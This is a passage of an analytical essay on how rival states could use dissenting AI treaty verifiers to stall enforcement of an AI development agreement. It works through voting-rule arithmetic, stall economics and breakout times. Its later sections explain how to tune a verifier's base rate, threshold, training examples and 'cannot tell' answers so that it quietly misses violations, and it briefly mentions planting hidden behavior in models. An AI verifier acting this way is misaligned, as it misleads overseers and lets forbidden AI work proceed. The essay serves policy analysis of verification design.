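# Manufactured disagreement between treaty verifiers as a way to stall enforcement

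## What a verifier is and how one dissent can block action

International agreements that limit weapons or other dangerous technology usually give each side some way to check on the others, which diplomats call verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. A verifier is the person, body or AI system that judges whether a party is following the rules.

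Rival states might one day use AI verifiers to police an agreement on AI development, perhaps with each side building its own. If nobody may act until the verifiers agree, a cheating state can block action with a single dissenting verifier, even if it hides its cheating imperfectly. It can build or tune a verifier to dissent, or argue that an existing dissenter should count for more. No two rivals appear to share an AI verifier today, so the evidence on how such stalling works comes mostly from arms control, trade law and regulation.

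### From evidence to enforcement

A compliance case starts with evidence, such as satellite images, power records, chip inventories or a whistleblower's documents. A verifier examines the evidence and reaches a verdict of violation, no violation or cannot tell. A council, court or agency then weighs the verifiers' verdicts and issues a finding, the official conclusion on whether the party broke the agreement. Enforcement follows a finding and can include extra inspections, sanctions or the loss of hardware.

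One objection can stop the case at each of these steps if the rules allow it. The suspected state can keep inspectors away from a site so that they never collect the evidence. It can present a dissenting verdict from its own verifier, and where the rules require agreement on a violation, a verdict of "cannot tell" blocks action just as "no violation" does. Under a consensus rule, where one objection is enough to stop a decision, its delegate can vote against the finding. If penalties need a separate vote, the delegate can object again. How much this helps a violator depends on the voting rules and on how much time it needs.

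### Why each side would want its own verifier

States that distrust each other have mostly done their own inspecting. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*

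The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of 99 verification mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, sorts them by who does the inspecting. The parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%) in bilateral agreements, but in only 53% of those in multilateral agreements, where international bodies did the rest. These figures describe what the treaties provided for, not how well verification worked.

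International bodies ran only 21% of all the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 that dealt with challenges, where one state suspects another of something specific. Thirteen is a small sample, but the pattern has an obvious explanation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They also observe that formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when the violator has a great-power patron. In an agreement between the United States and China, the suspect might itself be a great power.

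The verifiers would be AI systems mainly because of the volume of material. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement under which a state must hand over all the code and give access to all the data for a monitored training run before it starts. Human inspectors could not read that much, and good ones would be hard to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI companies. Automating the reading seems a natural response, though neither group proposes leaving the judgment to a machine.

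When a verifier is software, each side has to ask who built it. A rival's model might be designed to overlook certain things or leak secrets to the rival. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a more general tension, in which the openness that proves compliance also seems to make a state less secure. Some of the distrust is political. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicts that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and an official who shares that view is unlikely to accept the findings of a Chinese-built verifier. Chinese officials presumably have similar worries.

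### Honest and manufactured dissent

Verifiers can disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with cheating. Suppose two AI verifiers examine six weeks of power records from a data center, and one reports a forbidden training run while the other reports that it cannot tell. The second may have made an honest error because its engineers calibrated it on older chips. The two may also disagree honestly, if the load fits both a training run and heavy everyday use of existing models and the second verifier's designers wanted more certainty before accusing anyone. A good procedure must allow for honest disagreement because the lone dissenter is sometimes right.

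Manufactured dissent is a verdict, or an argument over verdicts, that someone produces to block or delay a finding rather than because the evidence supports it. In the same example, the second verifier's owners might have raised its threshold so high that no plausible power record could cross it. Or they might have left the software alone and sent lawyers to dispute the sensors.

Intent is rarely provable, because proof would take something like an internal order or a defector's testimony, and the state that holds such evidence has strong reason to hide it. Inspecting the software may not reveal intent either, because, as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can say with certainty why a modern AI system made a particular choice. A rule that set a dissent aside only after someone proved bad faith would therefore almost never apply. Lowering the standard to mere suspicion would let the accuser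 decide the case, since an accuser with a weak case can always call an honest dissent manufactured.

### A worked example: the draft superintelligence agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, is detailed enough to follow a case through. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far smarter than people. It bans training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, the usual measure of how much computing goes into a model) and requires approval for runs above 10^22. Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration, treat its numbers as guesses, and concede that the political will for it does not exist yet.

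An Executive Council, which at first consists of only the United States and China, governs the agreement. A Coalition Technical Body collects declarations and coordinates inspections. Under Article X, the two countries also run separate verification efforts that build on their intelligence services. (The draft doesn't mention AI verifiers, but they would fit into these national efforts.) The technical body must give both countries all its information, unfiltered. Article X doesn't require the countries to share their own intelligence in return, so two honest verifiers could be working from different evidence.

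Scher and colleagues value the separate efforts as redundancy. They are right when it comes to noticing a violation, since either country can catch what the other missed. Redundancy helps less with acting on a violation, because the draft has no rule for what happens when the two countries reach opposite verdicts.

Suppose the United States suspects a forbidden training run at a Chinese data center. The case works just as well the other way round.

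| Step | What the draft requires | Time limit | Can China stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the concern | China acknowledges the notice | 36 hours | No, though the reply can be empty |
| Clarification | China explains | 5 days | No, though the explanation can be evasive |
| Approval of a challenge inspection (an inspection of a site that another party suspects) | Consensus of the council; at most 20 inspections a year in one party's territory | None | Yes |
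| Choice of inspectors | Both countries approve the team | None | Yes, by rejecting names |
| Access to the site | China opens it after the council's call | 24 hours | Only by openly breaking the agreement |
| Finding of a violation | The council determines it | None | Yes, on the natural reading |
| Enforcement | The council may require more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions" | None | Yes, on the same reading |

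The time limits add up to six days and bind the accused state but not the council, which can take as long as it likes to decide whether to inspect and then whether a violation took place. Article XI also lets the council ask the technical body for more documents and hold closed technical sessions while it deliberates. Scher and colleagues say they set limits of hours and days in the hope that parties would wait for a ruling before acting on their own, but that is a lot to expect when the ruling itself has no deadline.

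Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions, and without it a proposal fails. The draft doesn't define "proactive", so a lawyer could argue that a finding of violation falls outside the rule. That would change very little in a council of two, where a majority requires both members. If China were accused, it would have to vote to convict itself unless the accused loses its vote, and nothing in Articles III, X or XI takes that vote away. This looks deliberate, because otherwise the accuser could convict alone, and neither country would sign that. The draft allows the council to grow, but a larger council would still decide by consensus.

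The accused party can also object less openly, through the choice of inspectors. The technical body keeps lists of inspectors the parties have already approved, which should shorten negotiations, but the draft doesn't say what happens if China objects to everyone on them. This kind of parity also hampered the commission that supervised the Korean armistice.

The United States can do little by going around the council. The technical body can pause a declared training run if monitoring finds worrying capabilities. That amounts to an interim freeze, a temporary and reversible halt during a dispute. But any council member can veto the technical body's decisions, including this one. The body's Director-General can also change the training thresholds immediately for thirty days without the council's approval, but changing the rules doesn't help prove that someone broke them.

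The same draft makes better use of the veto elsewhere. A training run between the two thresholds may start only after American and Chinese inspectors on site have both approved it in writing, so either side can prevent the run by refusing. When the two sides must instead agree on whether a secret run has already broken the rules, a refusal protects the run.

### Protective Actions

Article XII of the draft allows action despite a dissent. If there is credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, a single state may take Protective Actions without a vote, such as cyber sabotage, seizing chips or military strikes on AI hardware. Outside emergencies, it should first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where both countries hold vetoes. It must also publish a statement of what it is targeting and when it will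 stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against measured actions that meet these conditions.

So the United States could still act alone after a Chinese veto, but only with trade measures that may work too slowly, or with sabotage and force against a nuclear-armed state. An accuser with good but not overwhelming evidence will often prefer to wait, and a stall is meant to produce that delay.

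The opposite danger is that a faulty or dishonest verifier could lead to an attack on a data center that was following the rules, because the acting state judges for itself whether its evidence is credible. The council reviews each action only afterwards, and the acting state can use the same veto to block a decision against it.

### What had been proposed by late 2026

Governments were discussing nothing this ambitious. The plan for official talks on AI came out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned early on that concerns over intent, access and verification could hinder them. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese account, in Xinhua's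 *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), also includes a communication channel for AI incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) says neither measure comes with verification or enforcement and classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the trade site ChinaTechNews (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*,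 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Outside government, people disagreed about how much to attempt. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, made a modest proposal for "AI safety in parallel". Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, called for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and argued that it could work without trust. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. In August, IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended using the official dialogue to prepare verification measures.

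The technical proposals were further along than the politics, though not ready to use. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with both Chinese and Western authors, set out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and cautioned that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centers compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes includes a mutually verified data center, which could check sensitive computations without exposing their contents. If both sides trusted it, they would have fewer honest reasons to disagree about the evidence, but a council member could still vote against the finding.

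## When stalling pays: voting rules and the time a violator needs

A violator benefits from stalling only if a dissent delays the finding long enough for the violator to finish the forbidden project.

### Three verifiers, two rules

Suppose three verifiers examine every suspected site. Each has a detection rate of 90%, so it reports nine in ten real violations, and each raises a false alarm against one complying party in twenty. Their mistakes are independent, meaning that an error by one makes an error by another no more likely. (These are round numbers for illustration, since nobody has measured such a system.)

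If a finding requires all three verifiers to report a violation, the rule catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, of real violations. If two are enough, it catches 97.2%, because it adds the 24.3% that exactly one verifier misses. Unanimity looks much better for innocent parties. All three verifiers accuse the same innocent party in 0.0125% of cases, while at least two do so in 0.725%.

If the suspected state owns the third verifier and builds it never to report a violation, a unanimity rule catches nothing. A two-of-three rule still catches 81% of violations, the cases in which both honest verifiers report one. Because a verifier that never reports violations would look suspicious, the state might instead tune it to detect 30% of them. The verifier would then have some real accusations on its record, and unanimity would still miss about three violations in four.

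| Third verifier | Violations caught, unanimity | Violations caught, two of three | False findings, unanimity | False findings, two of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.9% | 97.2% | 0.0125% | 0.725% |
| Always dissents | 0% | 81% | 0% | 0.25% |
| Detects only 30% | 24.3% | 86.4% | at most 0.0125% | at most 0.725% |
| Always accuses | 81% | 99% | 0.25% | 9.75% |

The bottom row shows the weakness of the majority rule. A verifier that always accuses needs only one of its two honest colleagues to make a mistake, which happens in 9.75% of cases. If a complying country went through all 20 of the yearly challenge inspections that the draft superintelligence agreement allows, three honest verifiers deciding by two-of-three would produce a false finding about once in seven years. If one of the three always accused, the panel would produce about two a year. The majority rule therefore makes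 it harder for one verifier to block a true finding, but easier for one to bring about a false finding. A complying country could reasonably insist on unanimity to avoid that risk, and a country that planned to cheat could give the same reason.

Adding verifiers eases the problem. With five of the same quality and a rule of three out of five, one verifier that always votes "no violation" lowers the share of violations caught from 99.1% to 94.8%, and one that always votes "violation" raises false findings from 0.12% to 1.4%. Two verifiers, one per country, would deadlock like the draft's council of two. A third would make a majority possible, but the two countries would have to agree on who builds it.

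It is optimistic to assume that verifiers err independently, because the same tampering will fool all three if they read the same power meter. If all three always err in the same cases, both rules catch 90% of violations and produce 5% false findings, so unanimity no longer gives any extra protection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check on large-scale AI work, including security features in the chips, taps on the traffic between chips, whistleblowers and national intelligence. Verifiers that relied on different methods would come closer to the independence assumed in the example, though engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

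### What juries suggest about unanimity

So far each verifier has voted according to its own evidence. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) asked what happens when jurors also consider how the others will vote. Under their unanimity rule, one vote to acquit frees the defendant, so a juror's vote changes the result only if everyone else votes to convict. A juror who wants the right result should therefore vote as if everyone else had voted to convict. But if everyone else thinks the defendant is guilty, that is strong evidence of guilt and may outweigh the juror's own doubts.

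The same reasoning applies to the three verifiers. Suppose half of all suspected cases are real violations, and everyone wants a finding whenever a violation is more likely than not. If one verifier sees nothing wrong but the other two honestly report a violation, the odds of a violation are still about 34 to 1, so the first should vote with them. But when all three reason this way, their votes carry less information. In equilibrium, where none of them could do better by voting differently, each votes "violation" in about 26% of the cases in which its own evidence looks clean. Unanimity then produces false findings against 2.7% of innocent parties, compared with 0.0125% under honest voting, and catches 79.5% of violations. A two-of-three rule produces fewer false findings and catches more violations, because no verifier gains by voting against its evidence.

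Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise as the jury grows. Software wouldn't reason about other voters unless someone designed it to, but the engineers who set its threshold know the voting rule. If two other systems have to agree before anything happens, the engineers have less reason to be careful.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) replied that, unlike in this model, a split jury can lead to a mistrial instead of an acquittal, and real jurors talk before they vote. In the working paper behind the article, Coughlan (1997) found conditions under which adding either feature to the model makes honest voting rational, and showed that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

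In the example, suppose a unanimous vote settles the case either way, and any split leads to a fresh examination with new evidence. If the verifiers vote honestly, this procedure eventually catches 99.9% of violations and has a false-finding rate of about 0.015%. Both rates are better than under the two-of-three rule, and a violation takes an average of 1.4 rounds to settle.

A blocker, however, can keep the retrials going for a very long time. If one verifier always dissents, 99% of the rounds on a real violation end in a split, and the other 1% clear the violator. Coughlan's defense of unanimity holds for jurors who want the right answer, but whoever controls a manufactured dissent doesn't want it. Discussion before the vote may not help much either. Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than some people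 had thought.

Unanimous agreement can be suspicious. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan models a court whose judges may all be under the control of someone who wants a conviction. If they are, they convict unanimously whatever the facts, so a unanimous conviction is weaker evidence than it looks, while a lone dissent suggests that the judges were free of that control. Dewan uses this to explain a rule of the Sanhedrin, the capital court of Talmudic law, under which a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict.

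With three independent verifiers, a unanimous accusation multiplies the odds of a violation by 5,832. If there is a 5% chance that the accuser secretly controls all three, perhaps through a common supplier, the factor falls to about 15. A two-to-one vote to accuse multiplies the odds by 34, so it is then stronger evidence than a unanimous vote. The two are equally strong when the chance of such control is about 2%. This argument applies when the accuser is the likely cheat. If the suspect instead owns one of the verifiers, it would use that verifier to produce a lone dissent.

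### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term veto player for anyone who must agree before the status quo can change. He argues that change becomes harder with more veto players and as their preferences move apart. Adding a veto player whose preferences lie between those of the existing ones makes no difference, because any change that satisfies them also satisfies the new player.

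Any single verifier can block a finding under a unanimity rule, while a two-of-three rule means that blocking takes two. But even a panel that catches 97.2% of violations achieves nothing while the suspect keeps a veto in the council, as it does in the draft. Adding neutral members wouldn't remove that veto, and they might have vetoes too.

A veto preserves the status quo, so in a dispute over a secret training run, it lets the run continue. Under an interim freeze, disagreement would instead keep the chips idle, and the accuser, rather than the accused, would have a reason to stall.

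### The condition for a profitable stall

Suppose a violator can hold up a finding for T months. Write q(T) for the chance that it finishes the forbidden project in that time, G for what finishing is worth to it, and c(T) for what the stall costs. The stall pays when

q(T) · G > c(T)

Stalling might bring sanctions from countries that are already convinced, draw closer attention to the violator's other sites, and lead the accuser to lose patience and act alone. In an invented example, finishing is worth 100 to the violator, and each month of stalling reduces that value by 4.

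| Length of stall | Chance of finishing | Expected gain | Cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 5 | 12 | No |
| 6 months | 20% | 20 | 24 | No |
| 9 months | 50% | 50 | 36 | Yes |
| 12 months | 90% | 90 | 48 | Yes |

This violator would lose by stalling for three months but gain a lot by stalling for twelve. It will start only if it expects to keep going, so a believable cap on the total delay could deter it.

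The condition also assumes that a finding was coming and that the dissent would prevent it. A verifier that always dissents cuts the chance of a finding by 72.9 percentage points under unanimity, but by only 16.2 points, from 97.2% to 81%, under two-of-three. If the violator bears the full loss whether or not the dissent changes the outcome, a twelve-month stall has an expected gain of about 66 under unanimity, well above the loss of 48, but only about 15 under two-of-three. If the violator bears a loss only when the stall succeeds, dissent is worth trying under either rule, so the penalty has to apply to failed attempts too.

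More states would cheat if cheating succeeded more often. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a similar effect for nuclear weapons, in which two or three additional states secretly try to build a bomb once AI tools help bomb-makers more than inspectors. In the middle of its three scenarios, these additional states raise the ten-year risk by a little over a third.

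*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a fuller model of a pause between a leading AI power and a follower. Either country can secretly resume development, but if monitoring exposes it in time, the other restarts too and both race. In the main example, cooperating is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating without a response is worth 3.2 to the cheater, and a race is worth 1 to each. A 32% chance of exposure in time is enough to deter cheating, because cheating is then worth 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as cooperating. That threshold is surprisingly low, though a country that cheated anyway would get away with it 68% of the time.

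Gan assumes that findings are public and truthful, so the model has no disputes over them, but it does include a delay between a finding and the response, which stalling would lengthen. With no delay, both countries have reason to keep to the pause through month 18.9. A one-month delay shortens that to month 14.8, and a two-month delay to month 10.9. By the same formula, if the delay is slightly more than five months, the pause is never worth joining. Gan chose the inputs for illustration and doesn't offer the dates as forecasts, but an agreement with margins like these could not withstand much stalling.

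The value of finishing, G, is also uncertain. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first once it restarts. Cheating benefits the violator only if even a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because the violator can use it before the other side catches up.

How fast the other side can respond also matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements in which devices attached to AI chips enforce the rules. A country that secretly found a way around the devices on its chips could build a lead while its rival was still working out how to unlock its own. On this view, an agreement that only verifies what the chips are doing would probably be more stable.

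### Breakout time for AI

Breakout time is the time a violator needs to finish what the agreement forbids. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. *AI Breakout Time* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes a similar limit for AI, under which a skilled, well-funded team starting from the most capable permitted AI would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The margin is wide because the estimates are poor. Institutions would still have time to react if negotiators aimed for three years and got one, whereas aiming for one year might leave them only four months.

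Published estimates of the time a violator needs run from a few months to more than a decade, mostly because they assume different amounts of computing power. The longest is for a small hidden project. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5%. A six-month stall would gain almost nothing for a project that slow.

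In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats with its whole national program catches up with a paused leader in 12 months. If it had as much computing power as the leader but still started six months behind, it would need 4.4 months. When two countries are equally capable, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once.

Stalling seems most useful to a state that misuses large data centers the inspectors already know about. Hiding the activity there is hard, but the state may not need to hide it for long if it can keep the verifiers arguing. A violator that has to build a data center first needs more time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest plan for one drawing a gigawatt allows twelve. Finke also puts the American lead over China at around seven months,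 so a seven-month stall could be worth as much as the entire lead.

These times change as the pause goes on. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months even while both countries obey the pause. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two, although the capability gap stays the same. A procedure that takes ten months to expose a violation would be fast enough on the first day and too slow a year later. A related objection from the researcher Tom Davidson appears in the project's suggestions for further work on *Plan A*. Chips that pile up during a pause are "dry tinder", because a country could quickly redirect them to forbidden research if the agreement broke down.

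Scrapping the chips would give enforcers far more time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the supply chain behind them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Their draft keeps the chips so that people can keep using existing AI. They concede that this might leave too little time to stop a determined violator, but they are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce would be enough.

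### Why faster algorithms shorten it

Better algorithms let a violator do the same work with fewer chips or in less time. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that would take a hidden cluster twelve months today would take four months with next year's methods and about six weeks with the following year's. If the rate were sixfold, the run would take two months with next year's methods.

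Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, by the same estimate. Another advance of that size would shorten the twelve-month run to about seven weeks, perhaps with little warning.

Shortening the project can make shorter stalls worthwhile. In the invented example above, a three-month stall had a 5% chance of success and lost money. If better algorithms halved the time the project needed, the same stall would have a 20% chance of success, for an expected gain of 20 against a cost of 12.

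Algorithms are also much harder to contain than chips. A leaked method can reach every hidden project, while the number of chips each one holds stays the same. A reply in the discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A* gives this as the reason the scenario advances AI mainly through more computing power and tightly limits new algorithms. But that choice also adds to the stock of chips that worries Davidson. Scher and colleagues would restrict both the size of training runs and the research itself.

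Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress and distributed training among the core difficulties for verification. Distributed training spreads one large run over several sites, so clusters of around 5,000 chips, each too small to worry about alone, could together carry out a forbidden run. Inspectors would then have more places to check and less time to check them.

AI that can do AI research would make these problems worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that breakout times may then be very short even with limited computing power. Countries might have to delete their most capable systems and return to weaker ones, and verifying this appears difficult. *AI Breakout Time* argues that each step toward dangerous AI helps with the next, so the last fifth of the way goes faster than the fifth before it. The essay would let the authority in charge of a pause respond to a leaked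 algorithm by lowering the permitted level of AI and ordering the destruction of the strongest models. A violator can stall that decision too if it requires consensus.

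## Building or tuning a verifier that will not find violations

A state that wants its verifier to miss violations can adjust settings that every verifier needs and that even honest engineers would disagree about. An outsider who reviewed the settings one by one might find nothing to object to.

### The starting belief

A verifier that weighs evidence needs a starting estimate of how common violations are, called a base rate. Suppose sensors at a data center record a pattern of power use that appears in half of all forbidden training runs but in only one in a hundred ordinary workloads. The pattern is 50 times as likely under a violation, so by Bayes' rule the verifier should multiply its starting odds of a violation by 50.

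A verifier whose starting belief in a violation is 20% has odds of 1 to 4, which the evidence raises to 12.5 to 1, or 92.6%. A verifier that starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which the same evidence raises to about 1 to 2, or 33.6%. If each must be 90% sure before it reports a violation, the first verdict is "violation" and the second is "no violation", although both verifiers calculated correctly. The verdict changes at a starting belief of about 15%.

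| Starting belief | After one such piece of evidence | After two independent pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.6% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 84.7% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 33.6% | 96.2% |
| 0.1% | 4.8% | 71.4% |

Both starting beliefs can come from the same opinion of the suspect. Suppose everyone agrees there is a 20% chance that a country is cheating at exactly one of its 20 large data centers, and nobody knows which. The chance for any particular data center is then 1%. When inspectors examine one site, an accuser will be tempted to start from 20% and the suspect from 1%. The 1% figure is correct if inspectors chose the site at random. If they chose it because of a tip, the right figure is higher, but the tip can't then be counted again as evidence.

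An outsider would see only a number in a settings file and a plausible justification for it. The owners of a verifier that starts by assuming a 1% chance of a violation might cite years of inspections that found nothing. In the first years of an agreement there is no such record, so any starting number is partly a guess.

Honest disagreements that come from different starting beliefs shrink as evidence accumulates. The verifier that started at 1% finds a violation after a second independent piece of evidence, while the one that started at 0.1% needs a third. A state that relied on the starting belief alone would therefore have to pick an extreme one, which is harder to defend, or find a way to exclude the second piece.

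### Thresholds, training examples and definitions

The 90% threshold is a choice too. Reporting a violation only at a probability of 90% or more amounts to treating a false accusation as nine times as bad as a missed violation. At 99% the ratio is 99, and even the verifier that started at 20% would not report this case. There is a good argument for a high threshold between nuclear powers, since a false accusation might end in an attack, so to outsiders the threshold looks like ordinary caution.

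Publishing the threshold doesn't fully solve this. Developers could scale down the verifier's confidence so that it hardly ever rises above 85%, and a 90% threshold would then rule out nearly every report. They could justify this as a correction for overconfidence, which is a common fault in AI models.

With an AI verifier, the factor of 50 also comes largely from the training examples. Confirmed violations will be rare, so developers will have to simulate most of them, and they also decide which ordinary workloads to include for comparison. If they add many legitimate workloads that look like forbidden training, the verifier's estimate of how often the suspicious pattern appears in ordinary cases may rise from 1% to 5%. The factor then falls from 50 to 10, and a verifier that starts at 20% ends at 71.4%. The change looks like an improvement to an outsider because the training set is larger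 and more varied, and it may be one if the country's data centers do run such workloads. Developers could also leave out examples of a forbidden run spread across several sites, on the grounds that nobody has ever confirmed one.

More evidence does not help when verifiers disagree about what counts as a violation. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations without specifying when one run ends and the next begins. A company trains a model with 6 × 10^23 operations, saves it, changes the data and then trains it for another 6 × 10^23. One verifier adds the two figures and reports a violation, while another counts two permitted runs. The second verifier's owners could point out that companies often update their models, and that a rule covering all the training a model had ever received would eventually catch harmless updates.

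Rules can also limit which evidence the verifier may use. It might accept readings from sealed sensors but ignore whistleblowers and a rival's satellite images. Informants do lie and rivals do forge things, and courts exclude evidence for similar reasons. But if the second piece of evidence in the table came from a whistleblower, the verifier that started at 1% would end at 33.6% instead of 96.2% under this rule. The rule helps a cheating party most when that party controls the permitted sources.

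A verifier also needs a way to report uncertainty. If it can answer only yes or no, it has to report a one-in-three chance of cheating as "no violation", which is misleading, so an honest designer would also allow "cannot tell". But the verifier can then give this answer in every difficult case and never be wrong. Suppose that out of 100 real violations it reports 30 and answers "cannot tell" for the other 70. Its owners can truthfully advertise that it has never given a wrong verdict, although it detects only 30% of violations. An outsider who looked only at its errors would conclude that it was cautious and reliable.

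A state wouldn't have to push any of these settings very far. Take the verifier that starts at 20%, multiplies the odds by 50 and needs to reach 90%:

| Change | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% against a threshold of 90% | Violation |
| Start at 16% | 90.5% against 90% | Violation |
| Multiply the odds by 40 | 90.9% against 90% | Violation |
| Raise the threshold to 92% | 92.6% against 92% | Violation |
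| All three | 88.4% against 92% | No violation |

Any two of the three changes are enough to reverse the verdict. Nobody could seriously describe a move from 20% to 16% as sabotage, and a reviewer who tested each change separately would find that none of them altered the verdict in this case.

Small changes like these work only when the evidence is close to the threshold, but the violator knows what its own violation looks like. It can tune the verifier to narrowly miss that kind of violation and leave it accurate on everything else, including most cases outsiders would think to test. An accuser can adjust the same settings in the other direction to get a verifier that reports violations on weak evidence.

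Developers can also plant hidden behavior in a model, so that it performs normally until it meets conditions they have chosen.

### How far national AI models differ

Models from different countries might disagree even if nobody tuned them to. The closest evidence comes from research on models' political views. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked a range of popular models to describe many politically prominent people in the six official UN languages, and compared the moral judgments in the answers. Models from different regions judged people differently, and the same model gave different judgments in different languages. They concluded that a model's stance appears to reflect the worldview of its creators. Models from the same country also differed. The American ones diverged on progressive values, and the Chinese ones split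 into an internationally focused group and a domestically focused one.

Later research makes the national differences look less clear-cut. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) places Chinese and Western models in one political space by asking them identical questions in one country's four national languages. Its central claim is that a model's measured bias depends on the instrument. It also cites results suggesting that models mostly converge. One 2026 study put 96.3% of models in the libertarian-left quarter of a popular political quiz, and another found that models agreed with left-wing parties more than 75% of the time on a German voting-advice questionnaire. So much agreement would be surprising if models simply copied their creators' politics. Perhaps they agree on the domestic questions in such quizzes but differ on how a country should be governed. On that subject,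 Buyl and others report that Chinese models favor centralized government and Western ones favor liberal democracy.

The language effects may matter more for verification. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites a study in which translating the German questionnaire into English moved a model's position by 3.5 points. In another study it cites, by Urman and Makhortykh, Google's former chatbot Bard refused to answer 90% of queries about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. A refusal by a verifier would amount to "cannot tell". Two countries could run identical software and get different verdicts because one fed it documents in Chinese and the other in English.

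*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) is the closest in form to a compliance dispute. It tests which country's account a model favors when two countries describe a historical event differently. The dataset has 14 events between the United States and China, such as the early American sanctions, 19 between Britain and China, and 29 between the Soviet Union and China. These sets are small. With 14 events, changing one answer moves a model's score by about seven percentage points.

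None of these studies gave a model a treaty and sensor readings and asked it to decide whether someone had broken the rules. A model that prefers centralized government might read a power log exactly as its rival does. Compliance questions also have right answers that designers can check on staged cases, which is rarely true of opinions about politicians. National bias seems more likely to matter when a verifier has to judge whether an official's explanation is believable, or whether an informant has a motive to lie. Even a large difference on such questions wouldn't show that anyone had intended it, because it could come from the text each model learned from.

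### Almaz-Antey and flight MH17

States and their companies have long produced technical dissents without AI. On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the warhead of a Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft system, had exploded just outside the cockpit. Criminal investigators traced the launch to a farm field near Pervomaiskyi, in territory held by Russian-backed separatists.

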